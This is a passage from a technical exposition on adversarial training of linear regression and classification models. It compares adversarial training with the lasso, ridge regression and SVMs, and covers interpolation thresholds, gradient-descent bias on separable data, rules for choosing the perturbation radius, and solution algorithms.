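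L2 training and ridge regression also gave similar weights, except that the weights from L2 training all collapsed to zero at a radius of about 10^(−0.5), or 0.32, while the ridge weights only decayed slowly toward zero as the penalty grew. The formula λ = ε² + εA/‖w‖₂ explains the difference, because the equivalent ridge penalty λ goes to infinity as the weights approach zero, even though ε remains finite.

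### Large radii: all weights are zero

We can calculate the radius at which this happens. Starting from w = 0, a small step v changes the worst-case error, to first order, by

(2/n) (ε‖v‖_q Σ|y_i| − v·Xᵀy)

where Xᵀy is the vector whose j-th entry is Σ_i x_ij y_i. The largest value of v·Xᵀy over steps with ‖v‖_q = 1 is ‖Xᵀy‖_p, by the definition of the dual norm. No step therefore improves on zero exactly when

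ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖_p / ‖y‖₁

This is Proposition 3 of Ribeiro and colleagues. In the three-example dataset, the threshold is 2/15 for the original outputs and 1 for the centred ones.

Multiplying all the outputs by ten leaves the adversarial threshold unchanged but raises the lasso's threshold, λ = (2/n)‖Xᵀy‖∞, tenfold. The adversarial threshold never exceeds the largest ‖x_i‖_p in the training data. At that radius, a perturbation can move any training input to the origin, so the inputs carry no reliable information. Ridge regression has no such threshold, and its weights are zero only if Xᵀy is zero.

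### One example, then two

At small radii, adversarial training differs more sharply from the lasso and ridge regression. Consider a single example with y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1, under L2 perturbations. Any part of w perpendicular to x would add to the norm without changing the prediction, so the solution has the form w = αx. The square root of the worst-case error is

|1 − α| + ε|α|

Between α = 0 and α = 1 this is a straight line with slope ε − 1. If ε is below 1, the minimum is at α = 1, where the model fits the example exactly. If ε is above 1, the minimum is at α = 0. At ε = 1, every α from 0 to 1 is equally good. Ridge regression minimizes (1 − α)² + λα², which gives α = 1/(1 + λ). The lasso with a single feature x = 1 gives α = 1 − λ/2 until λ reaches 2, and α = 0 for larger λ.

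| ε or λ | Adversarial training | Ridge regression | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

With one example, the solution jumps from an exact fit to zero as ε increases, but with two examples there can be a range of ε where it is neither. Let x = (1, 0) have target 3 and x = (0, 1) have target 1, and use L-infinity perturbations. For ε of 0.75 or more, both weights are zero. As ε falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the first weight grows smoothly from 0 to 2 while the second stays at zero. Below 0.5, the solution is (3, 1), which fits both examples exactly.

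The lasso also passes through (2, 0) and ends at (3, 1), but it moves gradually between them as λ decreases. Adversarial training produces the solutions in between only at ε = 0.5, where they tie. Every solution it produces is a lasso solution for some λ.

The jump occurs because the worst-case loss has a corner at zero residual. With c = ε‖w‖_q, the loss (|r| + c)² has slope −2c just below r = 0 and +2c just above it. Moving a residual away from zero therefore raises the loss immediately, and this increase may exceed the reduction from smaller weights. An L1 penalty sets weights to exactly zero in the same way. Ordinary squared error is flat at r = 0, so a small departure from an exact fit barely raises it, and any positive lasso or ridge penalty makes that departure worthwhile.

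### Small radii: the minimum-norm interpolator

When the features outnumber the examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data exactly. These weight vectors interpolate the data, and the smallest one in a given norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression converges to the minimum-L2-norm interpolator as λ goes to zero. The lasso can have several solutions in this setting, but those that a standard path-following algorithm finds converge to the minimum-L1-norm interpolator. Both methods interpolate only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

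Adversarial training interpolates at every radius up to a threshold. Theorem 1 of Ribeiro and colleagues assumes that the n rows of X are linearly independent. Let z be a vector with one entry per example that maximizes z·y subject to ‖Xᵀz‖_p ≤ 1. The minimum-norm interpolator ŵ, with size measured in the dual norm, then solves the adversarial problem if and only if

ε ≤ 1/(n‖z‖∞)

The entry z_i is the rate at which the interpolator's norm changes as the target y_i changes. The threshold therefore depends on the example for which allowing a small residual would reduce the norm the most.

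The sufficiency of this condition has a short proof. By duality, z·y equals ‖ŵ‖_q. Any other weight vector w, with residual vector r, satisfies Xw = y − r, so

‖w‖_q ≥ z·Xw = ‖ŵ‖_q − z·r ≥ ‖ŵ‖_q − ‖z‖∞ Σ|r_i|

Allowing residuals that total Σ|r_i| can thus reduce the norm by at most ‖z‖∞ times that total. A mean square is at least the square of the mean, so the square root of the worst-case error is at least A + ε‖w‖_q. Substituting the bound gives

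A + ε‖w‖_q ≥ ε‖ŵ‖_q + (1/n − ε‖z‖∞) Σ|r_i|

If ε is at or below the threshold, the bracket is nonnegative, so no weight vector has a lower worst-case error than ŵ, whose error is (ε‖ŵ‖_q)². In the two-example case, z = (1, 1) and the threshold is 1/2, which matches the direct calculation.

Stefansson and colleagues refine the theorem for problems with several optimal z, where the correct choice is the one with the smallest L-infinity norm. They compute it by solving two convex problems in turn. First they find the maximum of z·y, and then they minimize ‖z‖∞ among the vectors that attain it. For L2 perturbations there is a closed form:

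z = K⁻¹y / √(y·K⁻¹y), where K = XXᵀ

The 2023 paper also gives bounds on the threshold that don't require computing z. For L-infinity perturbations, n times the threshold is at least the smallest singular value of X divided by √d and at most the largest singular value multiplied by √d. With 200 features, the upper bound is at least 200 times the lower bound, so it is usually worth computing z.

The 2022 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a simpler but incorrect bound, under which adversarial training interpolates whenever ε is smaller than the smallest nonzero absolute value in X. In the two-example case, that value is 1, but interpolation stops at ε = 0.5.

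### Comparison with the square-root lasso

The square-root lasso also interpolates at a positive radius, as Stefansson and colleagues show, because the root of the mean squared error has a corner where all the residuals are zero. Its threshold is

1/(√n ‖z‖₂)

where z is now the optimal vector with the smallest L2 norm. This is at least as high as the threshold for adversarial training, and usually higher. At the other end, the square-root lasso sets all weights to zero from the radius ‖Xᵀy‖_p/(√n‖y‖₂), which is never higher than the adversarial threshold. The square-root lasso therefore goes from an exact fit to zero weights over a range of radii that is no wider, and typically narrower.

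The adversarial loss has a corner for each example, so minimizing it can fit some examples exactly while leaving errors on the rest. The square-root lasso does not tend to fit individual examples exactly, because the root of the mean squared error has a corner only where every residual is zero.

### Experiments on interpolation

In the 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues generated 60 examples with 200 independent Gaussian features and a noisy linear output, and repeated the experiment five times. As they reduced λ, the training errors of ridge regression and the lasso declined gradually. Under adversarial training, the error dropped abruptly to zero, up to numerical precision, at the radius the theorem predicts. The same abrupt drop appeared with features that were noisy measurements of a single hidden variable, with random nonlinear transformations of the Diabetes variables, and with genetic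 data from wheat.

Adding features can also trigger the jump. The 2022 paper fixed the radius, kept the number of examples at 100, and increased the number of features until the model suddenly began to interpolate. This fits the later finding that, with 60 examples, the threshold rises as features are added. In the experiment with transformed Diabetes variables, the threshold fell, but it rose relative to the typical size of the inputs.

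Interpolators with more features solve the adversarial problem for larger perturbations, but this higher threshold does not guarantee robustness unless the weights are also small. Ribeiro and colleagues support the idea that more features make interpolators more robust with a bound on how much perturbations of radius ε_test can increase the root-mean-square error on new data. Their bound is the ratio of ε_test to the threshold, multiplied by the root of the worst-case training error at the threshold. For an interpolator, that root is the threshold times ‖ŵ‖_q, so the threshold cancels and the bound becomes ε_test‖ŵ‖_q.

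Below the threshold, changing the radius has no effect on the model. The model still fits all the noise in the training outputs exactly, and the only regularization is the choice of the smallest weights that do so. How much this hurts predictions depends on the data. The 2022 paper split the 504 wheat lines in the wheat dataset evenly between training and testing. With 1,000 genetic features, the lasso and L-infinity training, each at its best setting, predicted much better than the minimum-L1-norm interpolator. As the number of features rose to 16,000, the three methods came to perform quite similarly. The minimum-L2-norm interpolator did better than the minimum-L1-norm one with 1,000 features, but fell behind it as more were added.

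## Training classifiers: the penalty inside the loss

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers every margin m_i by ε‖w‖_q. Adversarial training therefore minimizes the average of ℓ(m_i − ε‖w‖_q), whereas conventional regularization minimizes the average of ℓ(m_i) plus λ‖w‖_q. Inside the loss, the dual norm's effect depends on how steep the loss is at each example's margin.

### The charge for each example

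The two standard losses are the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). Suppose ε‖w‖_q is 0.7, as it is for the weights (3, −4, 0) under L-infinity perturbations of radius 0.1. An added penalty of ε‖w‖_q would charge 0.7 for every example. Adversarial training raises the losses by these amounts instead:

| Margin before perturbation | Rise in logistic loss | Rise in hinge loss |
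|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.697 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.324 | 0.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.183 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 |

The loss increases by nearly the full 0.7 for badly misclassified examples and by almost nothing for confidently correct ones. The increase is never more than 0.7, because neither loss can rise by more than the margin falls.

The slope of the logistic loss at margin m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is also the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. If the unperturbed margins stay fixed, the adversarial loss therefore increases at a rate of εp̄ per unit of dual norm, where p̄ is the average probability of the wrong label on the perturbed training examples. A penalty added outside the loss increases the objective by λ per unit, however well the model fits. The penalty inside the logistic loss can fade towards zero as the perturbed margins grow, whereas under squared error even a perfect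 fit leaves a penalty of ε²‖w‖_q².

### Goodfellow's logistic regression

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the logistic case for L-infinity perturbations. The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method. The adversarial loss for one example is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

The published formula also multiplies the norm by the label. That is correct for the label +1, but for −1 it would make the perturbation lower the loss.

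Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of them after L-infinity perturbations of radius 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1. They considered this radius fair because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank, and people can still read the perturbed digits.

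Because the fast gradient sign method finds the worst-case perturbation exactly for this model, the second figure means that 99% of the images had margins below 0.25‖w‖₁. The model was trained only on unperturbed images, so the experiment demonstrates the vulnerability but does not test adversarial training.

Goodfellow and colleagues also compared adversarial training with L1 weight decay, the usual name in neural network research for an added L1 penalty. They argued that weight decay penalizes weights more than the damage a perturbation can do warrants, because its penalty remains after the margins have become large, while the penalty in adversarial training fades. But they noted that if a model is too simple to fit the data well, its margins stay small, so the adversarial penalty never fades and makes the underfitting worse.

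With more than two classes, weight decay overstates the damage even more. A linear model then has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the largest output. A perturbation can change the gap between the outputs for classes j and k by at most ε‖w_j − w_k‖₁. Weight decay penalizes ‖w_j‖₁ and ‖w_k‖₁ separately, as if one perturbation could always move the two outputs in opposite directions by their maximum amounts. Weights that the two classes share cancel in the gap but still add to the penalty.

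The evidence came from maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. An L1 penalty on the first layer was already too strong at a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network's error on the training data stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but brought no benefit.

The hundredfold gap between 0.25 and 0.0025 fits the argument, but it doesn't measure how much of the overstatement comes from the adversarial penalty shrinking on easy examples, because a penalty that sums the weights of all the units in a layer would be large anyway. For logistic regression, the formulas support a more limited conclusion. Setting λ equal to ε makes the average penalty too large by a factor of about 1/p̄. A smaller λ can correct the average, but no single λ can penalize hard examples more than easy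 ones.

The paper also tested random noise as a substitute that takes less computation. Maxout networks trained with noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained network. Linear models show why noise is so weak. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, so they typically move the output by about ε‖w‖₂, while the worst-case change moves it by ε‖w‖₁. With equal weights on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the worst-case change moves the output 28 times as far as a typical random one.

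### Hinge loss and the support vector machine

Under hinge loss, the match with an added penalty is exact for every example with a margin of at most 1. Such an example is already on the sloping part of the loss, so

max(0, 1 − (m − ε‖w‖_q)) = max(0, 1 − m) + ε‖w‖_q

As an example's margin rises from 1 to 1 + ε‖w‖_q, its penalty falls linearly from ε‖w‖_q to zero, and it stays at zero for larger margins. If all training margins are at most 1, adversarial training minimizes exactly the average hinge loss plus ε‖w‖_q. A model that fits well has many margins above 1, so its effective penalty is weaker.

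The support vector machine (SVM) minimizes the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. The three researchers who had derived the lasso from column-wise perturbations found a perturbation set for it too. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let all the examples share one budget ρ, so that the sizes of their perturbations may add up to at most ρ. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then for all weights and intercepts

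maximum over Σ‖Δ_i‖_p ≤ ρ of Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i + Δ_i) + b)) = Σ max(0, 1 − m_i) + ρ‖w‖_q

The left side cannot exceed the right, because moving an example by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most t‖w‖_q. The two sides are equal when the whole budget ρ goes to one misclassified example, which can raise its loss by ρ‖w‖_q because its margin is already below 1.

Xu and colleagues consider per-example budgets too conservative. To cover every perturbation that a shared budget of ρ allows, per-example budgets must let each of the n examples move by ρ, which permits a total of nρ. They use this to explain why ordinary regularized classifiers often do better than per-example robust ones when the noise is neutral rather than adversarial. Goodfellow and colleagues seem to say the opposite, that the added penalty is more pessimistic, but both claims are correct because the two groups hold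 different quantities fixed.

Take three examples with margins −1, 0.5 and 3, and weights with a dual norm of 7. The total hinge loss is 2.5.

| Perturbation budget | Worst-case total hinge loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 for each example | 3.9 |
| 0.3 shared among the examples | 4.6 |
| 0.3 for each example | 6.8 |

The shared budget does more harm than separate budgets when the total movement is the same, because none of that movement goes to the example with margin 3, where a small move has no effect. But separate budgets do more harm if the limit on how far any one example can move is the same.

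### When the data are separable

A dataset is separable if some linear classifier classifies every training example correctly. The theorem excludes such data because large weights can push every margin above 1, where the hinge loss is flat. Suppose the only examples are x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and the shared budget is 0.5. With w = 2 and no intercept, both margins are 2. The worst perturbation lowers one of them to 1, so the worst-case loss is 0, while the penalized objective is 1. Every w of at least 2 is optimal for the robust problem, but the SVM solution is w = 1. For separable data, the penalized objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

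The two problems can have the same solutions even when this condition fails. On separable data, it is enough for ρ to exceed the largest distance that a linear boundary can keep from every example, which is 1 here. Scaling the weights up after the smallest margin reaches 1 then makes the worst case worse.

Under Wasserstein perturbations of order 1, the worst-case average loss equals the ordinary average loss plus ε‖w‖_q, with no separability condition. As under squared error, these perturbations can move a tiny part of the data's mass very far. When the margin is far below zero, the hinge and logistic losses both rise by 1 per unit of lost margin, so the rise in the average loss can come arbitrarily close to ε‖w‖_q but cannot exceed it. Adversarial training adds less to the loss because it can move each example only ε.

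### Kernels and a false theorem

The separability condition matters most for kernel SVMs. According to Xu and colleagues, the transformed inputs Φ(x) are always separable with the widely used Gaussian kernel, so the penalty is again only an upper bound. Their kernel theorem also covers perturbations of Φ(x) rather than x, and these are harder to interpret.

Theorem 14, in the paper's appendix, was meant to translate exactly between perturbations of x and perturbations of Φ(x). For kernels of the form f(‖x − x′‖), where f is decreasing, it states that moving x by up to ε can raise the classifier's output exactly as much as moving Φ(x) by up to √(2f(0) − 2f(ε)).

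*Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi, 2013) disproved it with a Gaussian kernel, for which every transformed input Φ(x) has length 1. If the weight vector is Φ(x), the output at x is 1, and no change to x can raise it, because two vectors of length 1 have an inner product of at most 1. But for the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²) and ε = 1, moving Φ(x) freely by the permitted distance of 1.12 can raise the output to 2.12. The proof had wrongly assumed that the transformed inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space.

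The counterexample does not affect the SVM equivalence, since no other result in the paper relies on Theorem 14. Half of the theorem also still holds. Moving x never has a larger effect than the corresponding move of Φ(x), so protection in the feature space still implies protection against changes to the input, though it may be more than those changes require.

### Weights that grow without limit

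On separable data, the adversarial problem has no finite solution when ε is small enough. Let γ be the largest distance, in the attack norm, that a linear boundary can keep from every training example while classifying all of them correctly. If ε is below γ, some weight vector w keeps all the perturbed margins m_i − ε‖w‖_q positive. Doubling the weights doubles these margins and lowers the logistic loss. Repeated doubling therefore drives the loss toward zero, which no finite weights can reach. A penalty added outside the loss guarantees a finite solution for any positive λ.

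Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved this for models without an intercept and showed that the situation reverses when ε is above γ. Adversarial training then has a finite solution, and ordinary training with an added dual-norm penalty of some strength λ has the same one. They used the exponential loss, e^(−m), for which the reason is easy to see:

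(1/n) Σ e^(−(m_i − ε‖w‖_q)) = e^(ε‖w‖_q) · (1/n) Σ e^(−m_i)

Taking logarithms gives the log of the average unperturbed loss plus ε‖w‖_q, which moves the penalty outside the loss. Comparing slopes shows that λ is ε times the average unperturbed loss at the solution, so, as with squared error, we can't convert ε to λ before solving the problem. The logistic loss doesn't factor like this, so adversarial training with it may not be exactly equivalent to adding a penalty.

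### The direction that gradient descent finds

Below γ, the weights grow without bound under gradient descent, but their direction can still converge. Without an intercept, the direction alone determines the predictions. Many directions drive the loss to zero, and the training algorithm determines which one the weights approach. Researchers call this tendency the algorithm's implicit bias.

For training on unperturbed data, Li and colleagues credit Soudry and colleagues with showing that gradient descent converges to the L2 maximum-margin direction, the unit vector w whose smallest training margin is largest. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the gradient. The weight vector therefore approaches a positive combination of those examples, each multiplied by its label, which is the optimality condition for the maximum margin. The margin is measured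 in the L2 norm because gradient descent takes the steepest step as measured by Euclidean length.

With adversarial training, the perturbed margins take over this role. Li and colleagues proved that the direction converges to the solution of

maximize over ‖w‖₂ = 1: the smallest value of m_i − ε‖w‖_q

The dual norm comes from the perturbations and the L2 constraint from gradient descent. Under L2 perturbations, ‖w‖_q is 1 for every candidate, so the penalty lowers every candidate's margin by ε and the limit is the same as without adversarial training. Under other perturbations, the limit depends on ε. As ε approaches γ, the only directions that still have positive perturbed margins are those that keep every example almost γ from the boundary, so the limit approaches the maximum-margin direction for the attack norm.

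L2 adversarial training reaches the shared limit faster. Li and colleagues bound its error after T steps by roughly 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. But this rate requires knowing γ in advance and choosing a radius that gets closer to it as T increases. At a fixed radius ε, the weights still grow only logarithmically, in proportion to log t/(γ − ε) after t steps. For ε = 0.95γ, they grow 20 times as fast as in ordinary training, a large but constant factor. Li and colleagues used this radius in an experiment with four data points and saw a clear speed-up over 25,000 steps.

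### A two-point example

L-infinity perturbations can change the limit. Feng and Paudice analyse a dataset with the examples (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and radius 1/4. Without perturbations, the first example has the smaller margin whenever w_2 is positive. The best direction points straight at that example and is (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0.45).

For nonnegative weights, an L-infinity perturbation of radius 1/4 subtracts (w_1 + w_2)/4 from both margins. The perturbed margins are

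w_1/4 for the first example and (w_1 + w_2)/4 for the second

The smaller one no longer depends on w_2, because the perturbation can reduce the first example's second feature to zero. A negative w_2 would reduce the margins. The best unit vector is therefore (1, 0), with a perturbed margin of 1/4, and the limiting classifier gives the second feature no weight even though it is positive in both examples.

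The same calculation works for other radii. Up to 1/4, the limiting direction is proportional to (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε):

| L-infinity radius | Limiting direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1)/√5 |
| 1/8 | (3, 1)/√10 |
| From 1/4 to just below 1/2 | (1, 0) |

A perturbation of size 1/2 can erase both features of both examples, so the data are no longer robustly separable. The subtraction is the lasso's soft-thresholding rule, applied to the features of the critical example rather than to least-squares weights. Feng and Paudice prove that the rule holds in any dimension for a dataset with a single example x labelled +1, where the limiting direction has entries proportional to sign(x_j) · max(|x_j| − ε, 0).

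In the two-point example, gradient descent approaches the sparse limit extremely slowly. When both weights start at zero, the first step makes them positive, and every later step increases both. The first weight grows like 4 ln t. Only the second example increases the second weight, and its effect weakens as its margin grows, so the second weight grows like 4 ln ln t. The ratio of the second weight to the first therefore tends to zero, but only at the rate (ln ln t)/(ln t).

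If we ignore the constants in these growth rates, the second weight is still about a fifth of the first after a million steps, and reducing it to 1% of the first would take around 10^281 steps. Training this way therefore approaches a sparse classifier in the limit, but too slowly to produce one in practice. An L1 penalty on the same loss, by contrast, can produce weights of exactly zero at a finite solution.

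Feng and Paudice show that convergence on a fixed dataset is never slower than this, up to constants. For L-infinity adversarial training with logistic loss, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t/ln t for any constant step size. The earlier proof by Li and colleagues gave a slower rate and required step sizes that become exponentially small as the number of features grows.

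The constants depend on the dataset and can be very large. For any radius below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a single example on which the loss after T steps stays above a fixed positive value, whatever the step size. One of its features equals 2, and 16T⁴ others equal 1/(4T²), far below the radius. The limiting direction gives the small features no weight, but the L1 norm has a corner at zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing their weights back and forth across zero. With large steps, the combined L1 norm of these tiny weights cancels the progress on the main feature, while with small steps the main weight grows too slowly.

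On this dataset the loss also increases infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, such increases eventually stop, even with large steps.

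## Setting the radius and computing the solution

The results so far treat ε as given. In practice someone has to choose it, and an algorithm then has to find the weights.

### Attack size, noise and validation error

The most direct way to choose the radius ε is to set it to the perturbation one expects, such as a sensor's known tolerance or the known amount by which an attacker can change each feature. Noise in the outputs is a separate reason to regularize, even if all future inputs will be accurate. The radius should then be just large enough to keep the model from fitting the noise. Alternatively, one can train at many radii and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data.

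These approaches can give very different radii. The size of an attack doesn't depend on the number of training examples, n, but noise averages out as n grows, so the radius needed to control the noise shrinks roughly like 1/√n. With 1,000 uncorrelated features equal to ±1, a noise-based rule described below gives an L-infinity radius of about 0.16 for 1,000 examples and 0.0016 for ten million. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.01, the rule's radius is about 16 times that amount in the first case and less than a sixth of it in the second.

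The radius chosen by validation can depend on which error one measures. The ordinary error on held-out data does not account for attacks. For a linear model, the worst-case error is just as easy to compute, using the training formula with ε set to ε_test, the radius of the expected attack.

Even when ε_test is known, it need not be the best radius for training. In their 2023 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the training radius with the lowest error under attack was not always the radius of the attack. The two would coincide with unlimited data, because training at ε_test would then minimize the expected error under attack. A limited sample gives only an estimate of that error, and the weights that minimize the estimate partly fit noise. For example, if ε_test is below the interpolation threshold, training at ε_test fits all the noise, and a larger radius may do better.

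### Why the radius need not depend on the noise level

Suppose that the outputs are y_i = w*·x_i + ξ_i, where w* is the vector of true weights and ξ_i is noise. Let ŵ be the fitted weights, and let E be the average squared difference between ŵ·x_i and w*·x_i over the training inputs. For L-infinity adversarial training, the 2023 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues proves that

if ε > 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁, then E ≤ 8ε‖w*‖₁ (‖ξ‖₁/n + 10ε‖w*‖₁)

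The matching result for the lasso, which they adapt from a textbook, is

if λ > 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/n, then E ≤ 8λ‖w*‖₁

In both conditions, ‖Xᵀξ‖∞ measures how strongly the noise happens to line up with any one feature, and the regularization has to outweigh this. If the noise doubles, ‖Xᵀξ‖∞ doubles, and so does the smallest λ that meets the lasso condition. The condition on ε doesn't change, because it contains a ratio whose numerator and denominator both double.

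The adversarial objective can do this because its penalty grows with ‖w‖₁ at the rate 2ε(A + ε‖w‖₁), where A is the mean absolute residual. Near the true weights, A is close to the mean absolute noise, so noisier data automatically strengthen the penalty. With the lasso, the user has to account for the noise level when choosing λ.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and no feature value exceeds M in size, the conditions hold with high probability for

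λ proportional to Mσ√(log d/n), and ε proportional to M√(log d/n)

For M = 1 and n = d = 1,000, the scale √(log d/n) is about 0.083. Doubling the noise σ doubles the lasso penalty but leaves the scale for ε at 0.083, so the radius can be set without knowing σ. The prediction error still rises with the noise, and the radius still depends on the units of the features.

### A short proof with better constants

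Stefansson and colleagues prove a sharper bound that covers every attack norm. Write a for the mean absolute noise, ‖ξ‖₁/n. For adversarial training, their result is

if ε > 2‖Xᵀξ‖_p/‖ξ‖₁, then E ≤ 6aε‖w*‖_q + 2ε²‖w*‖_q²

The proof compares the worst-case training error at ŵ with its value at w*, which cannot be lower. At w* the residuals are the noise itself, so the worst-case error there is the mean squared noise plus 2εa‖w*‖_q + ε²‖w*‖_q². At ŵ, the worst-case error is at least the mean squared residual, which equals the mean squared noise plus E − 2c, where c is the average of ξ_i(ŵ − w*)·x_i. Therefore

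E ≤ 2c + 2εa‖w*‖_q + ε²‖w*‖_q²

Hölder's inequality and the condition on ε bound 2c by εa(‖ŵ‖_q + ‖w*‖_q). Keeping the penalty at ŵ in the same comparison shows that ‖ŵ‖_q is at most 3‖w*‖_q + ε‖w*‖_q²/a. Substituting both bounds gives the result.

The constants matter in practice. For L-infinity perturbations with M = 1, n = d = 1,000 and Gaussian noise, the choice of ε given by Stefansson and colleagues is about 0.38 for a guarantee that holds with 96% probability. That is more than four times the scale without constants, 0.083, and a large perturbation for features no bigger than 1.

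### Slow and fast rates

With ε proportional to √(log d/n), these bounds fall as 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many examples. This slow rate holds for any correlation between the features.

A fast rate of 1/n also requires that the perturbations be L-infinity, that only s of the true weights be nonzero, and that the features satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. Under this condition, a weight vector concentrated mostly on s features always produces outputs of a size comparable to its own, so no small group of features nearly cancels out. Xie and Huo (2024) proved this rate for adversarial training in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*. According to the 2024 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, Xie and Huo's bound is proportional to (s log d)/n, as it is for a lasso tuned with knowledge of the noise level.

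In September 2026, Stefansson and colleagues extended both rates to the whole Wasserstein family, from the square-root lasso to adversarial training, again with a radius that does not depend on the noise. Their fast bound grows with s² instead of s, so it is weaker when many features matter. In simulations, the error fell like 1/n with ten independent features and like 1/√n with two features correlated so as to violate the eigenvalue condition. The order of the Wasserstein distance did not affect these rates.

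The bounds also imply that, for Gaussian noise and enough data, a radius large enough to satisfy them lies above the interpolation threshold. An interpolator reproduces the noisy outputs exactly, so its error E equals the mean squared noise, which doesn't shrink as n grows. The bound on E does shrink, so with enough data it cannot hold for an interpolator.

### Simulated noise in place of cross-validation

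The true noise ξ is unknown, but if it is Gaussian, the distribution of the ratio ‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁ does not depend on σ. One can therefore simulate noise with any σ and compute the ratio using the actual features.

In a 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on the wheat data, predicting a trait of each wheat line from its genes. They set ε to half the simulated ratio and compared the result with a lasso whose penalty they chose by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. The two methods had comparable test errors. However, setting ε this way still involved some tuning, because they chose the factor of one half empirically after finding the theorem's factor of 3 too conservative.

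Their 2024 paper fixed one rule in advance for all datasets, setting the default radius to the 95th percentile of the simulated ratio, with no extra factor. For purely random outputs, this ratio is also the radius at which all weights become zero, so the default sets them all to zero 95% of the time. On the wheat data, now with 55,067 genetic features, Ribeiro and colleagues report an R² of 0.35 for L-infinity training and 0.38 for the cross-validated lasso. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain, and it is negative for a model that does worse than predicting the average. The interquartile ranges, 0.27–0.46 and 0.27–0.41, overlap almost entirely.

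The paper made the same comparison on seven other datasets, and also measured R² after worst-case perturbations of radius 0.2 to the test inputs:

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Lasso | Adversarial training, attacked | Lasso, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
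| Pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The default radius lowers ordinary R² by at most 0.05 and avoids the repeated fits of cross-validation. Its advantage under attack is harder to interpret, because cross-validation had chosen the lasso penalty for accuracy on clean inputs. The lasso and L-infinity training often produce nearly the same path of solutions, so a stronger lasso penalty might have removed much of this advantage.

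A default radius is most useful where cross-validation is difficult, as when summarizing a dataset with a few combinations of its features, a task with no outputs to predict. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial regression to make each combination sparse, and sets the radius to √(log d/n) times the value that would make all that combination's weights zero. On the wheat data, the resulting components reconstructed new examples about as well as those of standard methods and used fewer genetic features. The competing methods ran at default or simple fixed settings, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done if tuned.

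### The convex program for a general solver

For L-infinity perturbations, a general convex solver can handle the regression problem once we remove the absolute values. We introduce a variable u_j for the size of each weight and a variable t_i for the worst-case residual of each example, and then

minimize (1/n) Σ t_i²

subject to −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j for every feature, and t_i ≥ |y_i − w·x_i| + ε Σ u_j for every example.

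At the solution, each t_i is as small as its constraint allows, which makes it the worst-case residual. Each absolute value can be written as two linear inequalities, so this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem. Convex optimization packages, such as CVXPY for Python, do the conversion automatically.

This approach is reliable but slow when there are many features. Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that CVXPY's default method needs about 4n(n + d)² operations per iteration, whereas their own method needs n²d when d exceeds n. With 504 wheat lines (n) and 55,067 features (d), CVXPY's method needs more than 400 times as many operations per iteration.

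### Solving a sequence of ridge regressions

Their faster method turns the problem into a series of weighted ridge regressions. It uses the fact that, for positive numbers a_0, …, a_d,

(a_0 + … + a_d)² = minimum of a_0²/h_0 + … + a_d²/h_d

over positive shares h_0, …, h_d that add up to 1. The best shares are proportional to the a's. For each example, we take a_0 = |r_i| and a_j = ε|w_j|, so that the left side is the worst-case squared error. The right side contains only squares of the residual and the weights. With the shares fixed, minimizing over the weights is therefore a ridge regression, and with the weights fixed, the best shares have a formula. The algorithm alternates between the two:

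1. Set every example weight α_i and every feature penalty β_j to 1.
2. Find the weights w that minimize Σ α_i r_i² + Σ β_j w_j².
3. Set α_i = 1 + ε‖w‖₁/|r_i| and β_j = nε(A + ε‖w‖₁)/|w_j|.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

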